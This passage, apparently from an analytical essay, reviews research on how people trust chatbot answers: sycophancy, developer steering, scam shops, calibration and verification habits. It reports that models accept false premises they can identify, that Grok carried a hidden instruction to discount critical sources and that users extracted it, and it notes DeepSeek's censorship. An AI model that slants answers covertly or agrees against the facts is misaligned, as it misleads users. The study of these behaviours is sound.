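It is hard to say how many model errors come from sycophancy. Personal advice often has no right answer, and Reddit votes measure American opinion more than truth. But sycophancy can also affect factual answers. When a chatbot accepted the £25,000 ISA allowance, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or training may have made it less likely to contradict the user. The second explanation is plausible for the ECHOMIST falsehoods that Llama 3.1 70B accepted even though it could identify them. If so, some errors that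 seem to have no motive come indirectly from people's wish to be agreed with.

### Developers who steer answers

A developer can steer a model through post-training, hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or filters that block certain answers. Developers also use these methods to stop models repeating myths about vaccines, so whether steering makes answers less accurate depends on what the developer, or a government with power over the developer, wants people to believe.

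In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a hidden instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish them in future.

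In January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek declined to answer journalists' questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there has a legal reason to restrict such answers. Such a refusal can mislead someone who doesn't know about the killings, even though it isn't an error.

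The incentive heuristic is probably more useful here than for any of the other influences. Readers can easily find out who owns Grok or where DeepSeek is based, and guess which subjects are sensitive for the owner. Applying Alexander's bounded distrust, they would have good reason to check what Grok writes about Musk but much less reason to think he had interfered with its answer about the size of a pint.

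But users can know who owns a model without knowing what the owner has done to it. Grok's South Africa replies stood out because they had nothing to do with the questions. An instruction to leave out certain sources produces answers that look normal, and users discovered the one given to Grok only because they got it to reveal its instructions. The known cases may therefore be the clumsier ones, and they don't show how many answers developers have changed.

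### How many errors have a motive behind them

No one seems to have measured what share of model errors these influences explain, and that share would depend heavily on which questions people ask. Almost all the errors on Full Fact's list concern claims that somebody was already spreading, because those are the claims its reporters check. In Suzgun and colleagues' news audit, by contrast, failed or misdirected searches caused 72% of the errors. At most, the other 28% served somebody's interests, and it is very unlikely that all of them did.

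The scam-shop figures allow a rough estimate of how many of a person's bad answers would come from scams. Across the three chatbots, an average of 9% of answers showed a risky site. Suppose a person asks 1,000 questions, 20 of them about where to buy something, and 5% of answers to the other 980 contain an ordinary error. The person would get about 2 answers with risky shops and 49 with ordinary errors, so scams would account for about 4% of the total. If 100 of the questions were about shopping, the figures would be 9 and 45, and scams would account for 17%. These examples count every risky site as an error and ignore other mistakes in the shopping answers.

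Leaving sycophancy aside, a reasonable guess is that errors with a motive behind them are a small minority of the false statements people get from language models in ordinary use, and a much larger share of those they get when shopping or asking about a propaganda campaign. Including sycophancy could raise the number of such errors considerably, but nobody has worked out how often it explains why a model accepts a false premise.

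Even a small minority could make the heuristic useful if it were concentrated on the topics readers suspect. In the earlier example, checking by motive beat random checking only if inherited falsehoods added more than about 6 percentage points on contested topics. If shopping were the contested topic, Perplexity's rate of risky sites would be well above that threshold and Gemini's would be below it. ChatGPT warned users in about a quarter of the answers where it showed a risky site, and its rate would be almost exactly 6% without those answers.

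Someone about to buy from an unfamiliar shop has reason to look up who runs the site, whether or not an incentive influenced their chatbot's answer about it. The search takes a minute or two, and a mistake could give a thief their card details.

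## What people assume about a chatbot's motives and which answers they check

People will look for an advertiser, a scammer or a developer behind a chatbot's answer only if they think somebody could be using the chatbot to mislead them. Many people seem to think of machines as neutral. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State University, has tested a related assumption, called the machine heuristic, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people.

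### The machine heuristic

In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people look for a flight through an online chat agent, which was either a human or a machine. The agent found a flight and asked for a credit card number, and participants reported whether they intended to give it. They also responded to five statements about interacting with machines. People who strongly believed that machines are trustworthy were more willing to give their card number to the machine than to the human. Among people without this belief, the type of agent made no difference.

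In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the researchers suggest that people may trust machines partly because they believe machines don't gossip or plan to use their data unlawfully. Sundar warned that even if a machine has no ulterior motives, the people who build and run it might, and could use this trust to get private information from users.

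The experiment measured willingness to share private details, which is different from believing what a machine says. Someone could trust a machine not to steal their card number and still doubt what it tells them about baggage rules. The heuristic also combines beliefs about motive with beliefs about competence. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure it and found that six sets of words describing machines contribute to it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is clearly about sincerity, so a person with a high score might trust machines because they seem clever, without considering who gains.

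*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites Li's finding that people see algorithms' decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human decisions. The paper argues that chatbots strengthen this impression by writing like an encyclopedia, mentioning "studies", and having no visible race, gender or class. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), which is about LGBTQ+ people and AI advice on health and relationships, several respondents considered chatbots inherently unbiased towards any one human position. But some doubted that a chatbot could understand their circumstances, so people can believe a chatbot is neutral and still doubt its competence.

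Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' research on flattering advice also described the AI as objective or unbiased, and one praised it for not simply taking the user's side. This belief could make sycophancy harder to detect, because a user who expects a neutral verdict may treat the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation that they were right.

### How the same people judged websites and a chatbot

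*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people stop asking about motive when they move from the web to a chatbot. In the summer of 2023, the researchers had 30 adults research the same questions using both Google and Bing-Chat, the Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot. In one task, a friend who is short of money asks whether to buy an expensive detox kit based on a juice diet. Participants chose the other topic from a list that included Ritalin for children and radiation from wireless routers. The researchers watched them work and then interviewed them for about an hour.

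When participants explained how they judged websites, 26 of the 30 mentioned commercial interests. One physiotherapy student distrusted pages with pop-up banners and videos by people who seemed to be promoting themselves. Participants judged Bing-Chat mostly by whether it had summarised its sources accurately, and Dabran-Zivan and colleagues don't list commercial interests among the ways people judged it. Twelve considered the kind of sources the chatbot chose, and one of them complained that it had cited news sites when he wanted scientific ones. Some participants also said that machines were more objective and trustworthy than people, a belief that was noticeable only when they used Bing-Chat.

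This is what we would expect if people decide that a chatbot as a whole has no motive, instead of judging each topic separately. But participants may never have thought about whether Bing-Chat was neutral, because they had fewer reminders to do so. A web page selling detox kits has a brand name and a price on it, while a chatbot's summary of that page may have neither. Interviews with 30 people aged 18 to 39 can't distinguish these explanations, and what people mention in an interview depends partly on the questions.

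Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, saw a similar change in behaviour. They gave 22 people a search engine and a chatbot side by side and asked them to think aloud while answering four health questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Participants considered where an article came from in 16 of the 26 cases where they used only the search engine. They tried to verify the chatbot's answer in one of the 17 cases where they used only the chatbot, by asking it for supporting studies.

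The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and showed no links, so participants had no sources to judge unless they asked for them. One participant noticed this and said it worried them slightly, but decided to "trust 100%" what the chatbot said anyway. People who used only the chatbot had also been more confident of the answer before they started (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.2 for those who used both tools), so they may have seen less need to check.

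### Neutral, honest or on the user's side

Recent research measures trust in an AI's motives separately from trust in its competence. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post and, for some participants, also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Participants then rated the assistant on three kinds of trust, using a scale from 1 to 7:

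| Kind of trust | Example of a statement | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | The assistant has the expertise to analyse the post | 5.40 |
| Integrity | The assistant is honest | 4.81 |
| Benevolence | The assistant has my best interests in mind | 4.14 |

The benevolence rating is close to the middle of the scale, so participants seem to have trusted the assistant more for its competence than for its goodwill. This isn't clear evidence against the machine heuristic, because the benevolence statements are ambiguous when applied to a machine. Someone could disagree that a program has their best interests "in mind" because they suspect it serves someone else, or just because they think a program has no mind. These are opposite beliefs for the incentive heuristic, but either could produce the same rating.

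The first interpretation has some support. Mao and colleagues found that, after accounting for how intelligent participants thought the assistant was, those who saw it as more like a person rated its benevolence higher, but not its integrity or ability. Perhaps people have to see a machine as a kind of person before they can credit it with good intentions. If so, they would also have to see it that way before suspecting it of bad ones.

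*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. On average, respondents rated chatbots' answers 2.30 out of 5 for bias, where 2 meant "somewhat" and 3 meant "moderately". They gave 3.39 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness. The typical user therefore doesn't think chatbots are perfectly neutral, but respondents could have taken "biased" to mean political slant, flattery or unbalanced training data. Neither Warren, Eser and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues, in their experiment, asked whether people think AI companies slant answers to benefit themselves, the belief that would make someone check what Grok writes about Elon Musk.

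### Objective tasks and conversational answers

People may also trust chatbots more on topics that seem to suit a machine. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms more for tasks they see as objective. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* notes that people prefer a human when a task is subjective or involves a moral decision, because they think machines lack a mind and emotions.

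This complicates any test of the incentive heuristic, because mundane questions often look objective. The ISA limit is a number, while the causes of a war involve judgment and blame. If people trusted a chatbot more about the ISA limit, they might think nobody would lie about it, or just that computers are good with numbers. Stakes are another confound. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports in its literature review that people have more confidence in AI for computational or low-stakes tasks, and are more skeptical about it in healthcare, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles.

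The way a chatbot presents information can increase trust on any topic. *The Decision to Verify* cites work by Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that when information came in a conversation rather than as static text, such as a Wikipedia article, it seemed more credible and people were worse at detecting its inaccuracies. In the paper's own experiment on tone, 199 people answered the same six factual questions with a chatbot's help. For roughly half of them, the chatbot used emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. The others got the same information in a neutral tone.

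The friendly tone roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they decided what to trust. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Friendliness may therefore make people agree with a chatbot more, whether its answers are right or wrong.

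### Gardening, mathematics and medicine

Warren and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta at the time, also studied whether people's doubts vary by topic. They first interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. Participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, particularly about health or money, and one said that knowing this would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". But participants disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't have to.

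In the survey, 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted to make sure information for their own use was accurate, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it, and 38.9% said the subject was important or high-stakes. The options included concern about bias in the answer, but not concern that somebody might gain from a false one.

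Respondents also rated how important it would be to know that a chatbot wasn't confident in its answer. This was important to 79% for health, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions, but to only 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning, and 42% for games and role-play. Financial planning includes many dull questions, such as how much a saver can put into an ISA, so people don't seem to assume that a whole subject is safe because it is dull. However, they may have been thinking of investments that somebody wants to sell them.

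In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. It appeared either with no indicator of reliability or with one of five kinds, such as a confidence percentage or icons showing the sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

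| | Snake plant | Block | Labetalol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | 2 m/s² | Start at 100 mg twice a day |
| Wrong answer | Water every day, keep in direct sun | 8 m/s² | Start at 500 mg twice a day |
| Possible result of the mistake | A dead plant | A lost mark in physics | An overdose |
| Answer tells the user to consult a professional | No | No | Yes |
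| Average perceived accuracy, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

(The averages cover participants who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence.)

People doubted the medical answer more than the other two, whichever indicator they saw. They also trusted the chatbot most after a gardening answer, less after a mathematical one and least after a medical one. These differences were small. If the trust ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the gardening answer would have trusted the chatbot more than one who saw the medical answer about 57% of the time. On average, people rated even the medical answer well above the middle of the scale for accuracy, so they were slightly less trusting but not distrustful.

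Because each topic had only one question, any difference between the questions could explain the result. Many people have kept a house plant and some remember the formula for acceleration, but few know the usual dose of labetalol. The answers also ended differently. The gardening answer closed with a cheerful remark about a stylish plant, while the medical answer advised the user to consult a healthcare professional, and part of the "skepticism" about medicine could be a reaction to that advice.

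Participants also only rated the answers and didn't have to act on them. Someone might rate both a medicine dose and advice about a plant 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy, but look up only the dose before acting on it. The survey suggests that people check more when a mistake would matter, but researchers have to watch people search to confirm it.

### What browser logs record

For the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, participants installed a browser extension that logged the address of each page they visited while answering the six questions. They earned 10p for each right answer. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically, and it was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. A button beside it opened a Google search for the question.

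Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. The other 54 checked only some answers. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people opened a web page. They checked slightly more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, and much less often if they generally trusted chatbots.

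The timing of the questionnaires makes these links harder to interpret. Participants reported their general trust at the end, after seeing a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People who had checked its answers were more likely to know this, so checking may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them check. Participants also rated each question's difficulty after answering it, when a conflicting search result might already have convinced them it was hard.

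The experiment's main conclusion is that whether people check an answer depends more on the person than on the answer. This result may be partly because the questions were so similar. They included which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Participants had 10p at stake each time, and nobody had much reason to deceive them. Somebody who didn't check any of these answers might still check the dose of a drug.

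The sample was unusual too. Most people who dropped out did so when they learned they would have to install the extension. The researchers also excluded people who had accepted every answer and finished in under five minutes, some of whom may have been the uncritical users the researchers were looking for. The share of people who never check is therefore probably higher than these figures suggest.

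The logs also give a rare measurement of how often people open a chatbot's sources. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to link to its sources every time, but these links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check mostly did their own searches. By contrast, half of the participants in Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' research clicked on Bing-Chat's sources, but they were sharing their screens with a researcher. Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey also said that reviewing the AI's sources was one of their most common ways of checking.

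These results don't directly contradict each other, because 1% of pages isn't the same as 1% of people, and the search button gave participants an easy alternative. Searching separately may be the better method, since it can turn up a page that contradicts the chatbot. But self-reports of opening sources need some caution, especially since some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might not open them when in a hurry.

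### Checking as a habit

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent users routinely check a chatbot's answers, however much they trust it. In a survey of 153 people, 67% agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, while only 37% agreed that they generally trusted its answers. The correlation between trust and checking was practically zero (0.01).

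This seems to conflict with the browser logs, where people who trusted chatbots checked much less. But Pyae's result is less certain than it looks. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That interval is compatible with a weak tendency for trusting people to check less. Pyae also measured each attitude with a single question, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

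Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities. About 70% were students and three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, so they may have had to check answers for their courses or jobs, however much they trusted the chatbot. We can't tell from the survey how common checking is among the public, and it relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour.

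When asked what they always verified, 68% of these users chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% anything for work and 37% creative ideas. Facts and numbers were the two most common choices, which we wouldn't expect if people relied on the assumption that machines are good at objective tasks. Several had noticed chatbots making mathematical mistakes, which may have taught them to be careful. The list covers kinds of content, so we can't tell from it whether they treat a number about vaccines differently from a number about savings.

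### Stakes, unfamiliarity, difficulty or motive

A parent who does a search to check a chatbot's answer about a child's medicine might be worried about what a mistake could do, know little about the drug, think the question is too hard for a chatbot, or suspect that a drug company has influenced the answer. All four reasons lead to the same search, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting searches.

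People mention stakes more than the other three, and Warren and colleagues' experiment gives them some support, because participants still trusted the chatbot less on medicine after learning whether its answer was right. By then they no longer had to judge the dose, so unfamiliarity with labetalol can't be the whole explanation. The researchers asked participants how far they would trust the chatbot's responses, and they may have been thinking about what would happen if it got the next dose wrong. They may also have thought that chatbots were worse at medicine than at gardening.

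The evidence is mixed on whether people check more when a topic is unfamiliar. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people who relied on the chatbot alone had been more confident of the answer beforehand, which suggests that people check more when they know less. In the browser logs, familiarity with a topic had no clear effect on whether people opened a web page, but people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. So readers who check only unfamiliar subjects may miss errors in the ones they think they know.

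The labetalol question is mundane in the sense that no one has an obvious motive to give a false answer. If participants had judged each question by who might want to deceive them, they would have had little more reason to doubt the dose than the watering instructions. They did doubt the dose more, so people can be wary of a mundane answer. But the experiment can't rule out that they were reacting to medicine as a whole, a field in which many companies have something to sell.

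None of these studies isolates motive. To do so, researchers could ask everyone the same question, such as how often to replace a household water filter, to keep the stakes and difficulty constant. One group would read that filter companies have filled the web with pages recommending early replacement. A second would read that many pages about filters are out of date, a reason for doubt that doesn't involve a motive. A third would read neither warning. Half of each group would see the answer on a website and half would get it from a chatbot, and the researchers would log who checked it.

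If people checked more after the warning about companies than after the warning about old pages, the difference would probably be due to motive, provided they considered the two warnings equally serious. If that difference appeared with the website but not with the chatbot, people would not be applying their suspicion of the companies to the chatbot, even though it might have learned its answer from the same companies' pages.

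## Whether trust follows accuracy from topic to topic

If people trusted a chatbot more about water filters than about vaccines, they might be right, because it might make fewer mistakes about filters. The last step of the claim is that people's trust doesn't match a chatbot's accuracy, and is too high on mundane topics in particular. Testing this means measuring both how much people believe each answer and whether it is right. Researchers have done this for exam questions, trivia and puzzles, but apparently not for everyday questions grouped by who would gain from a false answer.

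### Measuring the fit between trust and accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ|

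where N is the total number of answers and nᵢ is the number in group i. For discrimination, they use the usual measure based on pairs of right and wrong answers, which is called the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Suppose a reader rates six answers from a chatbot.

| Reader's confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
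| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer right? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reader's confidence in the top four answers averages 87.5%, but only three of the four (75%) are right, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Confidence in the other two averages 65%, and one of the two (50%) is right, a gap of 15 points. The ECE is 4/6 × 12.5 + 2/6 × 15, or about 13 points. Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and the reader is more confident in the right answer in five of them, so the AUC is 5/8, or 0.625.

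Like average trust, the ECE can hide mistakes about topics. If a reader gives every answer 90%, and the chatbot is right about 80% of savings questions and 100% of an equal number of vaccine questions, the ECE is zero. To find such mistakes, researchers have to calculate the excess trust for each topic:

excess trust = average confidence − accuracy

The claim predicts that excess trust is higher on mundane topics than on contested ones.

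### What people think a model knows

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 Americans a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person rated 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The researchers compared people's ratings with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The table shows the AUC for people's ratings and for the model's confidence when people saw the model's ordinary explanations.

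| Model | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations. These readers were also less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because the readers were overconfident.

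Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones had 34, and the shortest replies had 9 and gave no reasons at all. Confidence rose with length. Across the three models, though, the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the replies without reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. (People's judgments improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.)

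The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They picked questions from across the range of the model's confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as on an ordinary exam would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they could have rated the right answers higher whatever the proportion of each.

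Knowing a subject didn't seem to help much. People who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the others, and this difference could be due to chance. Participants estimated their own knowledge, and few were experts, so specialists might do better.

The experiment covered ten exam subjects, but it can't show whether trust follows accuracy from one subject to another. Steyvers and colleagues chose 35 questions in each subject, and the spread of model confidence was similar across subjects. This would have removed much of the difference in accuracy between them.

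All three models are out of date. Newer experiments mostly find similar problems, though none repeats this one with a current model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small think-aloud experiment in which ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

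Using a model can still improve people's calibration by making them more accurate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who were completely certain of their work scored about 45% with a model's help and 35% without it. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the group with a model was less so.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are, on average, more confident than they are accurate. So even a chatbot that told users exactly how confident it was would lead them to trust it somewhat too much.

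### From one answer to the next question

People rarely know a chatbot's error rate on a topic, so they guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

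Most pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer about a sitcom wouldn't change people's estimate of a model's arithmetic, but that a mistake in chemistry would change their estimate of how well the model answers questions about metabolism.

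These inferences are reasonable for a human student but can fail for a language model. Llama 2 70B worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question. It also answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

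A better model can give its users a higher share of wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user realises how limited the arithmetic model is and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. If the user then decides that the calculus model is good at mathematics in general and asks it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the arithmetic model on every question.

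To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. The score for a question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is how likely people think it is to be right, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer compared with the benefit of trusting a right one. As with guessing on a test that penalises wrong answers, it makes sense to use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers then rescaled the average so that 1 was the best possible score.

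| Model | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested when mistakes were penalized lightly and worst when they were penalized very heavily. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given its wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for those of Alpaca, a much weaker model.

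That difference is tiny. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe, so it is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. There is stronger evidence that people would have trusted wrong answers from all eight models about equally, so they were no better at predicting where the strong models would fail.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own. They also expected its different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This can be reconciled with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't affect people's expectations about other questions, since someone who already thinks an AI is good at everything has little reason to change their mind after one more right answer.

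In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat success on a task that is hard for humans, or failure on an easy one, as strong evidence of an AI's overall ability. A reader who hears that models are making breakthroughs in mathematics might assume that they can get a savings limit right, and one who sees a model fail at something easy might underestimate it elsewhere. In Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was unlike the one they had expected, even though it was no less informative.

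### Tasks that look easy

People's sense of difficulty is some guide to where language models make errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They scored each question from 0 to 100 by how many people would be expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for instance, scored about 35. In nearly every case, the models made more errors as the questions got harder for people.

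But the models also failed some of the easiest questions, and better models didn't fix this. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. None of the Llama models reached 60% on the easiest questions in any of the five areas, after allowing for guessing. Readers who checked only the answers to questions that seemed hard would have caught a larger share of errors than by checking at random, but missed the failures on easy questions.

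Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. This was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Most of the participants weren't experts, and the models had no search tools or long reasoning, so the error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

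More recent research disagrees about how far human and machine difficulty match:

- In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles, accuracy generally rose with the number of people who solved a puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that had defeated everyone.
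- For the easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of current models across 19 narrower kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at models marking schoolchildren's short answers. How much human markers disagreed about a question didn't reliably predict how well the models would mark it.

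The negative correlation may partly result from Kelly and colleagues keeping only prompts that at least one model had failed. Current models rarely fail at logic, so the researchers may have had to write more intricate puzzles to make one fail, and people would also find those puzzles harder.

How hard a question is for people is probably most useful for predicting how hard it is for a model within one kind of task, when the same thing makes it hard for both. Zhou and colleagues rated geography questions as harder when they involved lesser-known cities, which also usually appear less often in a model's training data. Human difficulty is less useful for comparing different kinds of task, such as counting mugs in a photograph and solving a logic puzzle.

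The subject of a question may be no better a guide to accuracy. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject didn't explain the differences. So a reader who had tested a chatbot on ten tax questions might still not know how far to trust its answer to another.

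### Whether trust varies by topic

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat on each of five topics: public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. Only 38% did for personal relationships.

If people judged each topic by who might want to mislead them about it, we would expect them to trust chatbots noticeably more on public services than on elections or climate change. The difference was at most 7 percentage points. Each person rated only two topics, so each figure comes from about 670 people. With samples of that size, a gap of about 5 points between two topics could be chance. The results fit better with the idea that people judge a chatbot as a single source.

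The topics were broad, however. "Public services" could mean how to renew a passport or whether the government is ruining the health service. The researchers also asked how much people trusted newspapers, television and other sources on the same topics. They published the data, so anyone could check whether trust in newspapers falls more from public services to elections than trust in chatbots does. If it does, that would be some evidence that people apply the incentive heuristic to newspapers but not to chatbots.

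The survey by Ryser and colleagues gives more reason to think that people adjust their trust. It covered 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025, and 187 of them used language models. Knowing about or experiencing hallucinations left trust unchanged for 49% of the users, reduced it slightly for 20% and reduced it a lot for 31%. About half said they checked answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the possible consequences of a mistake.

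This is good evidence against the idea that people either trust chatbots blindly or give up on them after a mistake. But it doesn't show that trust matches accuracy, because Ryser and colleagues didn't measure whether any answers were right. One participant trusted the information "100%" when it was acceptable to be wrong, and 70–80% when it had to be correct. That is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but this participant's trust varies with how much a mistake matters, which doesn't affect how likely the answer is to be wrong.

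Another participant would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchasing decisions. Many companies gain when someone buys the wrong product, so the incentive heuristic would have suggested more care with purchases. This is only one person, but it shows how someone who decides what to trust by how important the question is can be less careful where companies have an obvious motive to mislead.

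All of this is self-reported, and Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants contradicted themselves, saying they always checked ChatGPT's output but also admitting that they accepted its summaries without question. A few people lost trust only after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the participants may have been more aware of hallucinations than most users.

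People's memories of mistakes may also mislead them about which topics are risky. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people recalled ChatGPT making errors mostly on highly specific or technical topics. Most thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. But people can remember only the errors they noticed. A programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't work, while someone who loses money because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for a benefit may never connect the loss with the chatbot.

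### Whether trust is too high on mundane topics

People probably trust wrong answers too readily. There is fairly good evidence that they can't easily tell right answers from wrong ones with older models, and nothing suggests that the problem has gone away. It is less clear that they trust current chatbots too much on average. About half the answers in the older experiments were wrong, but someone who gives a current chatbot's answers an 85% chance of being right might be underestimating it on many topics.

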